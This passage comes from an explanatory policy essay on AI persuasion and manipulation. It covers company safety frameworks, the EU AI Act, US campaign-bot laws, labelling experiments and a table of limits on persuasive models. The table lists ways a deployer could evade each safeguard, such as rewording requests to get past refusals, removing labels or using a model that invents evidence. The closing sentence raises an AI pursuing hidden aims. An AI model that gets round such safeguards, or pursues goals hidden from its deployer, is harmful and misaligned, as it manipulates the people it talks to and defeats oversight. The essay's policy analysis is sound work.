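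Google also expects harm from manipulation to develop slowly. It cites this and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to require costlier security for models capable of such manipulation. Both companies seem to see the harm as slow, but only Google keeps a threshold for it.

Critics objected to the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that including persuasion had been one of the best features of the original framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. The case for a separate threshold is that it commits a company to test each new model before release, while investigators can find misuse only after it has begun.

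OpenAI may revisit the decision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, though for cybersecurity reasons. OpenAI also revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, under the new version models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, but the company said its current models don't yet fully reflect it.

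Anthropic left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to these frameworks, because it thought researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough. It does train its Claude models to follow a written constitution, which tells them not to manipulate people.

Rivals' behaviour can weaken even a firm policy. When Google decides whether a risky model is safe enough to release, it may consider whether other companies already offer similar models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, though it promises to remain more protective than that rival. If every developer reasons this way, the least careful one strongly influences the rest.

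### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm", if they do so by using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques or by exploiting a vulnerability such as age or disability.

That last condition excludes a lot. Suppose a chatbot uses guilt and invented deadlines to get 100,000 people to sign a petition. Each person loses a few minutes and perhaps some self-respect, which is hardly significant harm, yet the petition might change a law. Akbulut and colleagues warn that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society. The ban also doesn't cover honest persuasion, however powerful. That is probably right, but it means the ban offers no protection against a campaign that wins simply because it has the better AI system.

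The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing these larger effects. It lists harmful manipulation, including of large populations, among the main risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, so OpenAI has agreed to assess manipulation in Europe even though its own framework no longer tracks that risk. But the code is voluntary, and its safety chapter is for developers of the largest models. It therefore doesn't cover a campaign that fine-tunes a small open model, though such a model can be very persuasive.

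US rules on AI in campaigns vary by state, and most concern fabricated images, audio and video. Florida requires a disclaimer on political advertisements that use AI to show a real person doing something that never happened, if the aim is to injure a candidate or deceive people about a ballot issue. A chatbot that argues with voters by text would normally fall outside that rule. California's broader 2018 law prohibits using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about whether it is a bot. A campaign can comply by disclosing that the bot is automated, without revealing what the bot is instructed to achieve. The law also covers sales, but not strikes or protests.

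### Whether labels work

Disclosure is popular with lawmakers. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* notes that the AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. It also notes that members of the US Congress introduced two bills with similar rules in 2023, but neither passed.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told one randomly assigned group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had written it, and told a third nothing about the author. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no significant difference to that effect, although 92% of the people who saw a label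 believed it.

The experiment used fact-based messages, and PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* suggests that distrust of AI may affect these less than other messages. The experiment also took place in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since. But its finding agrees with the later experiments in which chatbots introduced themselves as either AI or human, so people seem to judge the argument more than its author.

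AI labels can backfire. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less credible.

A label can still be worth having, because people may want to know what they are talking to even if knowing doesn't change their minds. It might have more effect if it included information relevant to the argument. Warnings of political bias do make a model less persuasive, but "written by AI" doesn't indicate which side the argument favors or who paid for it.

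### Other limits on what a model can do

| Limit | What it acts on | Cost to useful persuasion | How a deployer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | What people know about the source | Very little | Use a model that adds no label, or remove it |
| Accuracy requirement | Which claims the model makes | Small in tests on debunking | Use a model that will invent evidence, or choose true facts selectively |
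| Slower, shorter replies | How many claims fit into a conversation | Large, because people also learn less | Use a model without the limit |
| Refusal | Whether the model argues for a cause at all | Large if it covers whole subjects | Reword the request or switch models |
| Independent audit of slant | The lean that a developer builds into a model | Very little | Choose an unaudited model, or add a slant through the system prompt |

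Accuracy requirements have the best evidence behind them, because instructing AI to be truthful greatly weakened its arguments for conspiracy theories but barely weakened its arguments against them. However, a model can still mislead people by selecting which true facts to mention, and this is hard to police automatically. A developer could require the model to mention the strongest evidence on the other side, but somebody would have to decide what that evidence was, and a model that always mentioned it might be much less useful to an honest campaign.

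Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies only reduced its persuasiveness to that of coached debaters, who were quite persuasive, and a slow chatbot can still talk to thousands of people at once. Making every assistant wait a minute and a half before answering would be unreasonable for someone who wanted a recipe, so a developer would have to detect political persuasion and apply the limit only there. A parent asking about a vaccine would also get fewer answers in the same time.

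Refusals are the only one of these limits that can prevent a persuasive conversation altogether. They work well for narrow purposes that almost everyone rejects, such as terrorist recruitment, but less well for politics. A model that refuses to help any campaign also refuses small charities that can't afford canvassers, while one that refuses only some campaigns gives its developer power over which campaigns get help.

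Auditors can look for that kind of favouritism by asking a model to argue both sides of many issues and comparing the results. Published audits have so far mostly compared what models say. An audit of persuasion would also need real listeners, because the DeepMind study shows that text alone is a poor predictor of what people end up believing. Auditors also need access that companies can't easily withdraw. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations begin assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such assessments could also cover political slant.

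A deployer can escape most of these limits by switching models, and people running covert operations have already found ways around refusals. Rules on deployers would be harder to escape this way. A law could require campaigns to state a chatbot's purpose at the start of each conversation and keep transcripts for inspection, whichever model they used. It would be much easier to enforce against a registered party than against an anonymous operator abroad. It also wouldn't address the risk of an AI pursuing aims that its deployer didn't know it had.
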